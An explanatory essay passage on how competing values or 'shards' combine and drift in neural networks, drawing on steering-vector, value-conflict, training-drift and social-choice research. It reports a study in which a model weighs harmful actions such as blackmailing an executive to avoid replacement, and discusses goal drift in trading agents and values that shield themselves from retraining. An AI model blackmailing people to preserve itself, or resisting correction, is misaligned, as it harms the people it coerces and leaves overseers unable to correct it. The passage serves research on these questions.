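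Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested every pair of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with both vectors at full strength. Another language model scored the responses for each trait from 0 to 100. Three of the traits were defaults, which the model already showed strongly without steering, and the other 16 appeared mainly when steered. The researchers counted a trait as suppressed if adding the second vector lowered its score by more than 20 points:

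| Traits in the pair | Both survived | One dominated | Both suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two defaults | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One default | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| No defaults | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Values can suppress each other even when their bids add, so the fact that both traits survived in only 64 of the 171 pairs doesn't show that values in this model usually don't add. Adding health's bids to appetite's lowers the chance of eating the whole doughnut from about 70 to 21 per cent, and the chance of leaving it falls just as far from what health alone would give. By the standard Zeng and colleagues used, both values are suppressed, even though the bids add exactly.

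Two strong vectors may also disrupt the model simply because the total disturbance is large. Zeng and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with random ones of the same size, which would have shown how much of the suppression came from this.

Adding vectors in the middle of a network also differs from adding bids at its output. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a problem with adding vectors at successive layers. The first vector changes the activations that reach the second. Because the second vector was derived from an unsteered model, it may no longer push towards its intended trait.

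*ORBIT* (2026) describes two problems that also occur with bids. Some trait vectors are much longer than others and dominate the sum, as a value does when its bids are on a larger scale. Vectors can also overlap. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. At one layer, the cosine was −0.45 for "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 for "casual" and "empathetic". If all the vectors have length 1, adding "expert" to "concise" leaves 55 per cent of the push towards concision. Adding "empathetic" to "casual" increases the push towards casualness by 46 per cent, which is double counting of the kind that occurred with the two cravings for the same lollipops.

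### Goals against harms

The clearest test of addition so far measures log-odds directly. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave 252 dilemmas to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. Each dilemma paired one of 14 goals with one of 18 harms, and the model could achieve the goal only by doing the harm. For example, an assistant could avoid being replaced only by blackmailing an executive. The model answered with a single token, A or B, and the difference between the two tokens' logits gave the log-odds of choosing the harm.

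The researchers also asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms would be more severe. From these answers they placed the goals on one scale of importance and the harms on another, without ever comparing a goal with a harm. They then predicted the log-odds in each dilemma with

log-odds of harm = constant + weight × importance of the goal − weight × severity of the harm

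This formula explained 56 per cent of the variation in dilemmas left out of the fitting, compared with 23 per cent for importance alone and 30 per cent for severity alone. When the fitting excluded every dilemma involving a particular goal, the formula still explained 54 per cent of the variation in those dilemmas. It therefore meets the demand for predictions in new situations, which many accounts of a network's values don't make.

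Most of what the formula missed was also additive. The figure rose to 81 per cent when every goal and every harm had its own fitted number instead of its place on the scales, and to 89 per cent when a goal's effect could also depend on the harm. So addition is a good approximation in this model.

Putting 94 of the dilemmas into short fictional scenarios had an interesting effect:

log-odds in the scenario = −7.53 + 1.10 × log-odds in the bare dilemma

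The scenario acted much like an extra value that always bids about 7.5 for refusing. Scaling all the gates together would mainly have changed the multiplier, which stayed close to 1. A model with a 99 per cent chance of choosing the harm in a bare dilemma, or log-odds of 5, would have about a 12 per cent chance in the scenario.

The form of the answer also affected how often the model chose the harm. In the same scenarios, its chance of choosing the harm averaged 38 per cent when it had to pick a label. It chose the harm in 48 per cent of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 74 per cent when it had to act by calling a software tool. When it first had to find the relevant facts in a simulated mailbox, the figure was 3 per cent, but in 84 per cent of those runs it never reached either outcome. A low rate of harm is therefore poor evidence that caution dominates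 unless we know that the conflict arose.

This experiment tests how the model's choices combine. It can't show how the model computes them, because a single circuit that estimated importance and subtracted severity would produce the same log-odds as two separate bidders.

### Stated values in conflict

In other studies, models choose between named values. The models in *Are We Aligned?* (2025) consistently favoured safety over both human autonomy and transparency, and they generally put privacy and fairness ahead of performance. Several expressed no clear preference between fairness and privacy in more than half of their responses. This could reflect indifference or two strong bids that cancel out, and changing the context slightly would help distinguish the two.

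The ranking also depends on how researchers measure it. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten language models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their choices in concrete conflicts. The models generally gave abstract and system-oriented values lower priority in the conflicts than in the questionnaire, and practical, personal values higher priority. An additive model can account for this shift with gates, but only if it treats answering a questionnaire as a separate context. Questionnaire answers are therefore a risky guide to what a language model will do.

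In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a cognitive-science model of polite speech, in which a speaker weighs competing aims when deciding what to say. They estimate the weights that best describe a language model. These weights can be a useful summary, but the researchers choose the aims in advance, so a good fit is not evidence that the network contains a separate part for each aim.

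### Ten values on one line

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked for values in the activations themselves. They wrote requests that set two values against each other, such as one for step-by-step help knocking down a wasp nest, which opposes helpfulness to harmlessness. Their method gives each of ten values a number, called a loading, and reads a single number z from the model's activations. The predicted outcome of a conflict is

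margin = (loading of the first value − loading of the second) × z

where a positive margin means that the response protects the first value more.

The method could then predict conflicts it had not learned from. For example, it could learn about honesty from conflicts with helpfulness, learn about privacy from conflicts with autonomy, and combine the two loadings to predict a conflict between honesty and privacy. The score was the probability that the method ranked a response that violated the stated priority above one that respected it. Guessing would score 0.5, and the averages for five models were between 0.69 and 0.81.

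The method also changed behaviour. Across eight kinds of conflict in Qwen2.5-7B, pushing the activations one way and then the other along the predicted direction shifted the balance between the two values by an average of 43 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Directions fitted to the conflict itself shifted it by 59 points, and random directions shifted it by 3.

The method provides better evidence for a shared axis than for ten separate bidders whose bids subtract, because z is the same number in every conflict. It mainly separates protective values, such as harmlessness and privacy, from helpfulness and autonomy, and the predictions were weaker when two protective values conflicted. If harmlessness has a loading of 0.4, privacy 0.3 and helpfulness −0.3, raising z by 1 shifts the conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness by 0.7, but the one between harmlessness and privacy by only 0.1.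 A network with a single setting for caution would give similar results, and allowing a second number brought little improvement.

Che and Wu caution that they haven't identified the mechanism the model normally uses. Steering alone can't identify it, for a general reason that Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) explain in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Suppose the activations are two numbers, and only the first affects the later layers. Adding 1 to the first and 5 to the second then has the same effect as adding 1 to the first and subtracting 5 from the second, though the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions. A large network has many directions that don't affect the later layers, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect, at least when the changes are small.

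In one of their experiments, two standard methods produced vectors for positive sentiment with a cosine of −0.54, yet the resulting texts scored about the same. This is less conclusive than the mathematics, because two vectors that had very little effect would also produce similar scores. Still, the doughnut problem also applies inside the network, since being able to steer a behaviour with a vector doesn't show that the vector is one of the network's own parts.

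### Taking the parameters apart

A different approach divides up the parameters, which do the computing, instead of the activations. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a language model with 67 million parameters. Their method searches for components with four properties:

- Together, the components add up to the network's parameters.
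- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- Removing any combination of the components that an input doesn't need leaves the output almost unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

These conditions narrow the choice of split much more than behaviour does. The third would be especially useful for finding hidden conflicts. Suppose appetite bids 300 for eating the doughnut and health bids 300 for leaving it, with no option to eat half. Removing both values doesn't change behaviour, because the agent is equally likely to eat the doughnut or leave it in either case. A method that tested only this joint removal would wrongly conclude that neither value matters, whereas removing one at a time reveals both. Braun and colleagues train their method against the combinations of removals that do the most damage, so it should catch such cases.

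The researchers found components that people could interpret, and they edited the part of the model that predicts emoticons with predictable results. A theory of bidders needs parts that can be altered separately like this, but predicting emoticons is very different from valuing honesty or caution, and the model was tiny by current standards. Trying the method on the maze network would be valuable because it has two well-studied goals to look for.

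### Shards as recurring updates

Drori's proposal in *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* was to look for shards in recurring patterns among the parameter updates that reinforcement learning makes. A sparse autoencoder, a simple network that rebuilds its inputs from a few entries in a learned list, would find the patterns:

update ≈ a₁ × pattern₁ + a₂ × pattern₂ + …

Most of the a's are zero for any one update. Each pattern in the list is a shard, and one update can strengthen several shards at once. For example, a lollipop can reward both reaching and crying.

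Drori worried that the updates would take up too much memory, that the autoencoder might be too large to train, and that no short list of patterns would rebuild the updates well. Ten thousand updates to the maze network would take about 140 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, which is manageable, but for a model with 7 billion parameters they would take about 140 terabytes even at two bytes per parameter. Drori suggests using only some of the parameters, or training the autoencoder alongside the network and storing only the latest updates.

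It is harder to judge whether a short list of patterns would be enough. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changes only about 5 to 30 per cent of a language model's parameters. But in a model with 7 billion parameters, even 5 per cent is 350 million, and the changes needn't fall into a few patterns. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two versions of a coding model that had been trained by reinforcement learning for different aims. The difference between them was spread over every layer, and within each layer the ten strongest directions explained only 10 to 19 per cent of it. Yet the middle half of the layers accounted for the whole difference in behaviour.

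These studies measured the total change from training, whereas Drori's method would divide up the individual updates. The method may still work, because thousands of simple updates could add up to a complicated total. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports a more worrying result for anyone who hopes to catalogue shards. The updates of two models trained separately by reinforcement learning were almost at right angles to each other, so a pattern that represents caution in one model might be useless for finding caution in another.

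Nobody appears to have published a test of Drori's definition. The nearest attempt is *Gradient Atoms* (2026), which computes how each training document would change the model's parameters and rebuilds that change from a short list of "atoms". The mathematical idea is the same as Drori's, but the changes come from documents rather than rewards. The method also rescales every change to the same size, which discards information about how large each one was. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) instead groups training examples by when the model improves on them along particular directions in its parameters, and recovers recognisable skills.

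Even a successful trial would not show that a recurring pattern in the updates is a value. The pattern might make a model more cautious, or it might just make its sentences shorter. To count as a value, it would have to favour some actions or outcomes consistently, and removing it should weaken that preference without affecting others.

### Does anything compete at the output?

All these searches assume that bidders exist. In *ML Interpretation Shard Theory*, Beren Millidge suggests instead that a network first classifies its situation and then acts, in which case there would be no bidders to find at the output. A child's brain might settle on "eat the lollipop" and only then convert this into arm movements. Any competition would be between interpretations of the scene.

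The maze results don't exclude this. The 11 channels are halfway through the network, and they contain the location of the cheese, not a bid for moving towards it. Later layers might add a bid for the cheese to a bid for the corner, or they might classify the maze as a "cheese maze" or a "corner maze" and follow one route. If values bid for actions, the last few layers should still contain support for the losing move, and removing the winning move's support should immediately make the network take the losing one. If the network classifies the maze first, those layers should contain no support for the losing move.

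According to a reply in the comments on the forum version of the essay *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, shards can work in two ways. Reflexive shards bid directly for movements, such as licking a lollipop, while others bid for control of a planner, which then finds the action that best satisfies them. This makes the theory more plausible for capable agents but harder to test, because failing to find competition at the output could always mean that the competition took place earlier.

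Another objection is that describing an agent as many shards predicts nothing beyond what follows from its being a neural network. Neural networks often learn to behave differently in different contexts, and almost any policy can be divided into fragments after the fact. Defenders answer that the theory uses the history of rewards to predict which goals will form. They expected the maze network to pursue the cheese in some mazes and the top-right corner in others, because training had rewarded it for finding cheese in that corner.

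That prediction was right, but it wasn't very risky, since this network was studied because it tended to run to the corner. The objection is fair against a claim only that a network contains shards. It is much weaker against a model that uses two values, gated by specified distances, to predict the network's choice in a new maze, because those predictions can be wrong, and about 18 per cent of them were.

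## How does the balance between values drift as the agent learns?

The maze network had finished training before anyone tested it, but in an agent that is still learning, rewards keep changing the gates and bids. The direction of the change depends on how the agent combines them. For example, a reward for eating half the doughnut strengthens both appetite and health if the agent adds their bids. If the agent picks one value at random and acts on it, the same reward doesn't change the balance.

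### Credit by covariance

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, adjust the numbers in a policy in whatever direction increases the expected reward. Suppose the agent adds its bids and learning changes only the gates. After action a earns reward r, the simplest method changes the gate on value i in proportion to

r × (bᵢ(a) − average of bᵢ)

where the average counts each action by its current probability. A value therefore gains strength when it bid more than its average for an action that earned a reward. Averaging over everything the agent might do gives

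expected change in gᵢ ∝ covariance of r and bᵢ

With both gates at 1, each value's average bid on the doughnut is about 1.79. Suppose leaving the doughnut earns a reward of 1 and the other actions earn nothing. The agent leaves it 21 per cent of the time, so the expected change in health's gate is 0.21 × (3 − 1.79), or +0.26, and the expected change in appetite's is 0.21 × (0 − 1.79), or −0.38. Making both changes in full raises the chance of leaving the doughnut from 21 to 47 per cent.

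A mixture learns differently because its weights have to sum to one. A learner can ensure this by giving each value a score and putting the scores through a softmax. Then

expected change in score i ∝ wᵢ × (Jᵢ − J)

where wᵢ is the value's weight, Jᵢ is the average reward from obeying that value alone, and J is the average reward from the mixture. With equal weights, the two rules give:

| Rewarded action | Adding: appetite | Adding: health | Mixture: appetite | Mixture: health |
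|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the doughnut | +0.26 | −0.38 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| Eat half | +0.12 | +0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it | −0.38 | +0.26 | −0.17 | +0.17 |

Rewarding the agent for eating the half portion doesn't change the weights in the mixture, whatever they are, because appetite and health each give that choice a probability of 26 per cent, so following either earns the same reward on average. In a logarithmic pool whose weights also sum to one, the same reward moves weight from the stronger value to the weaker until they are equal, because the agent is most likely to eat half when the weights are equal.

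A product of experts drifts exactly as the additive model does, with exponents in place of gates. In both models, a value's own gate doesn't appear in the covariance, so a value that had no influence on the choice gains as much as an influential one with the same bids. Credit is more selective if each gate is a lasting strength multiplied by a signal from the situation. Learning then changes the strength in proportion to the signal, and values that the situation leaves inactive don't change. This resembles how the lollipop shard grew in *Shard Theory*, but in the additive model an active value also loses strength if it bid against the action that earned the reward.

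Rewards can change the bids as well. For the additive model,

expected change in bᵢ(a) ∝ gᵢ × P(a) × (r(a) − J)

so the bids of a value with a gate of 3 change three times as fast as those of a value with a gate of 1. They also change towards whatever earns rewards. Enough rewards for leaving the doughnut would make appetite itself bid for leaving it, and it would then be an appetite only in name. *A biologically plausible embodied model of action discovery* makes a similar distinction in the brain, between a "louder action request" from the cortex and a striatum that is better at "listening to the request". In a single situation, the two kinds of drift can look the same.

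Under subsumption, an overruled layer has no effect on what the agent does, so a policy gradient does not update it. If health is in control for the week after a visit to the doctor, rewards during that week don't change appetite, which is exactly as strong when it takes over again. The balance can drift only through the trigger that puts health in control. If health takes over with some probability instead of always, learning raises that probability when following health earns more reward than following appetite, as in a mixture.

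### Why learning stalls

Suppose the agent can only eat the doughnut or leave it. Appetite bids 3 for eating, health bids 3 for leaving, and leaving earns a reward of 1. With equal gates, the expected change in health's gate is 0.75. If appetite's gate is 2 points higher than health's, the expected change falls to 0.007, because the agent leaves the doughnut and earns the reward only about once in 400 tries.

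Learning also slows once the rewarded value wins consistently, so the losing value keeps most of its strength. Suppose both gates start at 3. By the time the agent leaves the doughnut 99 per cent of the time, health's gate has risen to 3.77 and appetite's has fallen only to 2.23. Appetite now rarely affects what the agent does, but if a missed lunch doubles appetite's gate, the agent eats the doughnut 89 per cent of the time.

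However, whether the losing value keeps any strength depends on which options are available. If the agent can also eat half the doughnut, appetite's gate falls to about zero by the same point. Appetite bids for the half portion, which is the main alternative to leaving the doughnut, so it keeps losing strength for as long as the agent is tempted to eat half.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, found that the losing side can also get worse. They analysed a learner with two situations, two actions and a different correct action in each situation. In terms of the deer, it should drink when the waterhole is safe and bolt when there is a wolf. Each situation has its own adjustable logits, but the learner also has a shared bias that favours one action in both. Let J₁ be the probability of drinking when it is safe and J₂ the probability of bolting from a wolf. Under a policy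 gradient,

speed of J₁ = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and the formula for J₂ is the same with the two swapped. If the deer drinks correctly 30 per cent of the time and bolts correctly 5 per cent of the time, the speeds are about +0.078 and −0.005. The deer gets worse at escaping while it learns to drink, because its growing bias towards drinking applies everywhere. When it has almost mastered drinking, the pressure on the bias fades and bolting can improve, but by then it bolts so rarely that progress is very slow.

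More than half of starting points near zero performance lie in a region where one skill improves and the other doesn't. In simulations that began with low performance, 20 per cent of runs went through a very flat plateau. With eight situations, the learner mostly acquired the remaining skills one at a time, and each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the last. The plateaus disappeared when a teacher supplied the correct action, when the learner acted at random while training, or when each situation had its own network. So the plateaus require both shared parameters and a learner that sees only the results of its own choices.

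A related failure occurs in gated networks, where a small network divides each input among several expert networks. An expert with more weight receives more of the training signal, so it improves faster and gains still more weight, until a few experts handle nearly all the input. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first expert starts with nine times as much training signal as the second. A common remedy is to add a penalty for using the experts unevenly, which keeps the weaker ones in training. In an agent with several values, the equivalent would be to give each value some control even when another usually earns more.

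### Dopamine and the lever that stopped paying

*A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* (Gurney, Humphries and Redgrave, 2015) added learning to the basal ganglia circuit described earlier. Its simulated rat learns to press a lever for food, spends time elsewhere, and returns to find the lever no longer works. Unexpected food causes a burst of dopamine, and missing food causes a dip. These signals change the connections from the cortex to the striatum, which determine how strongly the striatum responds to a request for an action.

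Dopamine arrives after the neurons that promoted the action have fired. In the model, recent activity at a connection therefore leaves a mark, called an eligibility trace, that fades within seconds. If dopamine arrives before the trace fades, it produces a lasting change in the connection's strength.

While pressing the lever was rewarded, the connections to D1 neurons, which release an action, became much stronger. When the rewards stopped, those connections weakened, and the connections to D2 neurons, which hold an action back, grew to their highest level. The simulated rat stopped pressing partly because it had learned to suppress pressing. Gurney and colleagues then simulated a second box that shared half of the relevant inputs with the first. When the rat learned to press in the first box and to stop in the second, pressing partly returned in the first, as it does in real rats. This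 is another case of a value that was suppressed but intact, like the learned fear that came back after damage to the frontal cortex.

The covariance rule doesn't fully explain why a rat stops pressing a lever that no longer brings a reward. If no action earns a reward any more, reward doesn't covary with any bid, so the gates shouldn't change and the rat should keep pressing forever. Pressing takes a little effort, which would weaken the habit slowly. Dopamine dips weaken it faster because they reflect the difference between what pressing brings now and what it used to bring, so even getting nothing counts against pressing.

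The model rests on measurements of how connections in slices of rodent brain change. Gurney and colleagues searched a wide range of learning rules for ones that gave the activity they expected in each phase. In the rules they found, six of the eight components always had the same sign as in the slices. This match is impressive, though the expected activity came from their own model of action selection. In *Reinforcement determines the timing dependence of corticostriatal synaptic plasticity in vivo*, Fisher, Robertson and colleagues (2017) point out that slice experiments had produced conflicting findings, and they recorded from intact rats instead.

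Another difficulty is assigning blame to the right action. The connections to D2 neurons strengthen when those neurons are active and dopamine then falls. In the usual account, the active D2 neurons hold back the actions that the animal did not choose. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues, 2025) shows that this would make punished actions more likely. If a deer drinks and gets a nasty shock, the dip in dopamine would strengthen the neurons that were holding back bolting, so the deer would be more likely to drink next time.

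Their solution is a signal that returns to the striatum after the choice and excites both the D1 and the D2 neurons for the chosen action. The difference between the two kinds of activity selects the action, and their sum determines how much is learned about it:

change in (D1 − D2) ∝ dopamine signal × (D1 + D2)

Exciting both kinds of neuron equally raises the sum of their activity without changing the difference, so the signal can guide learning without disturbing the choice. Recordings from the striatum of freely behaving animals support the prediction that both kinds for the current action are active together.

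This also offers a way around the problem with subsumption. The returning signal can encode the action regardless of which part of the brain produced it, so the striatum can learn from actions it didn't select. An overruled layer that received this kind of signal could drift even while another layer was in control.

### Making bidders pay

The values considered so far pay nothing for their bids. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) traces the alternative to John Holland's 1985 bucket brigade, in which bidders compete for the right to act and the winner pays its bid to the previous winner.

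For example, suppose a doughnut worth 10 is in a closed tin. Once the tin is open, a bidder that eats doughnuts pays 8 for control, and the money goes to the bidder that opened the tin. The opener paid 5 for its own turn, so it makes a profit of 3 without eating the doughnut. If a bidder that only shakes the tin pays 6 for a turn and the opener wins the next turn for 5, the shaker receives that 5 and loses 1. These payments therefore pass credit back along a chain of actions and take money from useless bidders. Eric Baum's Hayek machine of 1996 also removed bidders that had gone broke and introduced new ones. Baum observed that the ideal bid for an action is its Q-value.

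According to Chang and colleagues, nobody had proved that these earlier schemes lead to good behaviour overall. A bidder that has to pay its full bid has a reason to bid less than control is worth. They instead used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A winner's profit is

reward + γ × next winning bid − second-highest bid now

If every bidder bids its action's true Q-value, none can do better by changing its bid, and the group behaves optimally. But there are also bad equilibria. Suppose control is worth 1 to one bidder and 2 to another, and the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays the second's bid of 0, and gains 1. The second would have to pay 100 for something worth 2, so it has no reason to outbid the first, and the less useful bidder gets richer every turn.

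Giving every bidder a clone fixes this. If the inferior bidder and its clone both bid 100, the winner pays 100 for something worth 1, so both learn to bid less. Clones also make the two highest bids equal, so each winner pays what the previous winner receives and no money is created.

In a test with four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the cloned bidders came closest to bidding those amounts. In a longer task with a single reward at the end of a chain of states, groups without clones failed to find the best policy. The cloned bidders also adapted faster than a single learner when the reward moved from a green goal to a blue one. Fewer of their parameters shifted, and by smaller amounts, which suggests that separate bidders can drift with less effect on one another.

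Betting gives a third way to control influence. Suppose each bettor divides all its money among the possible outcomes in proportion to its probabilities, and the bettors who backed the actual outcome share the pool in proportion to their stakes. Bettor i's share of the money, wᵢ, becomes

new wᵢ = wᵢ × Pᵢ(outcome) ÷ sum of wⱼ × Pⱼ(outcome)

Each bettor's wealth changes according to Bayes' theorem, as if it were the probability that the bettor's forecasts are right. If the chance of rain is 70 per cent, a bettor who always says 50 per cent will typically have about 1/3,700 as much money after 100 days as one who always says 70. Copying a successful bettor doesn't create extra influence, because the copy has to bring its own money.

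Of these schemes, betting gives the strongest protection against useless bidders, and a Vickrey auction without clones gives the weakest. Betting also avoids the stall, because every outcome tests every bettor, including the poor ones. If the chance of rain changed to 50 per cent, the ruined bettor would catch up in about another 94 days. But betting works for forecasts because everyone can see whether it rained. An agent that eats the doughnut doesn't find out how it would have felt if it hadn't, so values that bid for actions can't usually be tested this way.

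### Can values protect themselves?

An agent's values drift only in the situations it meets, and they influence which situations those are. Proponents of shard theory argue that values can therefore preserve themselves by steering the agent's experience, as the student's other shards did by turning down law school. Suppose eating a doughnut at the bakery earns a reward of 1. On average, each visit then raises appetite's gate by 0.26 and lowers health's by 0.38, so health can protect its influence by bidding against going.

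A simple value can't foresee this, so it would bid against going to the bakery only if learning had already tied that bid to the street outside. If going brings more reward than staying away, ordinary training on occasional visits also weakens the bid. The value is most secure when the stall keeps the agent from ever going, because the agent then never learns how rewarding the bakery is.

In a more ambitious version of the claim, values disguise their plans. An atheist who falls in love with a believer might think of respectable reasons to go to church, enjoy it, and end up converting. On this account, the relationship values foresaw the conversion and found reasons that wouldn't trigger opposition from the others. But if all the values use the same world model, the atheist values should foresee the conversion too. It seems simpler to suppose that each step was acceptable to every active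 value at the time, and that the rewards of going to church led to the conversion.

Some proponents suggest that an agent could also protect itself by controlling what it thinks about when a reward arrives. If it vividly imagined rescuing a puppy, the reward might strengthen altruism instead of whatever led to the reward. The agent would have to ignore reality at the right moments, so this could work only if the dangerous rewards were rare and predictable.

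*Value drift threat models* argues that we still wouldn't be safe if a very capable AI system had a thousand shards and one of them were perfectly aligned with humans. All the shards had to fit together in a way that once scored well on the training objective. In the additive model, the good shard's gate would grow only when its bids coincided with reward, and the other 999 shards could outbid it.

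Self-protection matters most if training is path-dependent, meaning that early experience has a lasting effect on the final values. Shard theorists emphasise path dependence, while others expect the reward and a network's bias towards simple solutions to matter more than the order of events. The two-action doughnut example suggests that part of the dispute is about how long training lasts. If leaving the doughnut always earns the only reward, a policy gradient eventually makes the agent leave it from any starting point, but a 2-point lead for appetite makes initial learning about 100 times slower. If training ends before the agent has learned to leave the doughnut, its values still reflect its early experience.

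### Training that forgets and training that remembers

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested path dependence directly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). They chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and trained language models on the two groups' answers mixed in 11 proportions. They then trained the models again on a different mixture and checked which group's answers the models gave.

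How much of an existing preference survived further training depended on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, could remove the preference from any starting point. Eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B started with between 0 and 99 per cent agreement with Democrats, and all of them became neutral when the new training mixture was between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, kept more of the old preference, and a balanced mixture left it almost unchanged. With group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average, some models couldn't return to neutral under any mixture.

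These differences are roughly what an additive model predicts. When a trainer supplies the target answer, the change in a gate is

change in gᵢ ∝ bᵢ(target) − average of bᵢ

The rarity of the target no longer slows learning. In the doughnut example where appetite's gate led by 2, health's gate would change by about 3 per example instead of 0.007. By contrast, rarity slows GRPO greatly, because GRPO learns only from differences among the model's own answers. If an agent leaves the doughnut once in 400 tries, only about 2 per cent of groups of eight samples will include a case where it does, and the model learns nothing from the rest. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the weaker training signal.

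DPO measures its progress from the model it started with. If a fraction p of the pairs prefer one answer to another, ideal training changes the log-odds between them by

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ k

where k is a constant that limits how far the model may move. A balanced mixture gives a change of zero, so the old preference survives. With k at 0.1, a 60–40 mixture changes the log-odds by about 4, which would take a neutral model to 98 per cent. This may be part of the reason that DPO exaggerated the imbalance in its training data, although supervised fine-tuning did so too.

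Old preferences could also persist after later training had reversed them in a model's answers. Liu and colleagues took models that had gone through three stages of training and trained them further on the answers of the group they currently opposed. Where the models had favoured the same party from the start, about a quarter of their answers flipped (25 per cent for Republicans and 28 for Democrats). Where later training had reversed an early preference, 83 per cent of answers flipped back in models that had first favoured Republicans, and 62 per cent in those that had first favoured Democrats. This resembles the way animals quickly relearn an extinguished habit, although the models had also been trained with different methods.

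In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked drift during more typical training. They used a second language model to judge whether a model's responses on topics such as immigration were supportive, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on real conversations with a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral response on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. Fine-tuning on synthetic instructions barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive response by 15 points.

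Later training on preferred and rejected answers usually changed values much less. With DPO, no stance on the three topics Bhatia and colleagues report moved by more than 13 points, though another method moved support for action on climate change by 27. They found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. When they built a dataset in which the two differed, preference training could reshape a model's values, in ways that depended on the algorithm. The covariance rule predicts both results. If reward is unrelated to what a value bids for, training should not move that value's gate, however long it lasts.

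Values can drift when an agent trains on material that seems unrelated to them. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences answer ordinary questions, including maths problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of their teachers' political, educational or religious leanings in every combination tested. We would not expect this if the bidders were completely separate, because maths problems should leave the political gates closed. Shared parameters could explain it, as they explain why the deer got worse at bolting while it practised drinking.

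None of these experiments clearly distinguishes an additive agent from a mixture, because rewarding one value at the other's expense shifts both kinds of agent in the same direction. Rewarding compromise would be a better test. After many rewards for eating half the doughnut, an additive agent should be more decisive about food when health isn't involved and about health when food isn't, while a mixture should be as decisive as before in both cases.

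### Drift within a single task

Researchers also use "goal drift" for changes that occur while a language model works with fixed parameters. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated this drift in agents that traded stocks in a simulation with two conflicting goals, maximising profit and minimising emissions. Every agent drifted from its assigned goal under pressure, and drifted more after spending longer on a different goal as a means to the assigned one. Explicitly telling the agents to ignore competing goals reduced the drift considerably.

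Newer models are harder to divert from their goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most of the recent models it tested resisted direct pressure in a similar trading simulation. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction.

In the terms used here, this is a change in the context gates rather than a drift in values, because the agent has learned nothing that would outlast the task. A long record of pursuing profit acts like the persistence bonus that kept the deer drinking. The inherited record seems to work the same way, even though another agent produced it. An additive model can represent both the record and the explicit instructions as bids, and it predicts that deleting the record would restore the original goal at once. If the drift came from training, deleting the record would make no difference.

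## Can an agent made of competing bidders act as if it had one utility function?

A utility function gives every outcome a number. An agent acts as if it had one when it always chooses the option with the highest number, or the highest average number if the outcome is uncertain. If an agent adds its values' bids on a common scale and the gates never change, the answer is plainly yes. The function is

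U(outcome) = Σᵢ gᵢ × bᵢ(outcome)

With both gates at 1, eating half the doughnut has the highest total. An agent that always picks the highest total therefore eats half every time, as if it liked half portions. A softmax agent sometimes eats the whole doughnut, but its policy still maximises the average of U plus a bonus for unpredictability, so one function describes it too.

### When a weighted sum is the only option

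The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's utility function has to be a weighted sum. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short proof. It starts from an older theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
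- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into two others doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

Harsanyi assumed that every member of a group meets these conditions, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. The group's utility is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the group also never goes against a unanimous preference, the weights needn't be negative.

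For example, suppose the agent can also have an oat biscuit, for which appetite and health both bid 1.5. A coin toss between eating the whole doughnut and leaving it also gives each value an average bid of 1.5. The biscuit and the toss are equally good by both values, so the agent must be indifferent between them. The biscuit must therefore be exactly halfway between eating and leaving the doughnut on the agent's own scale, as it is under any weighted sum of the two values.

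Both values prefer half a doughnut, at 2 points each, to that coin toss. An agent that settles the conflict by tossing a coin between their favourites therefore gets a worse result by both values' standards. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* similarly argues that an AI combining many people's preferences can make a choice that is bad for everyone if it uses anything other than a weighted sum.

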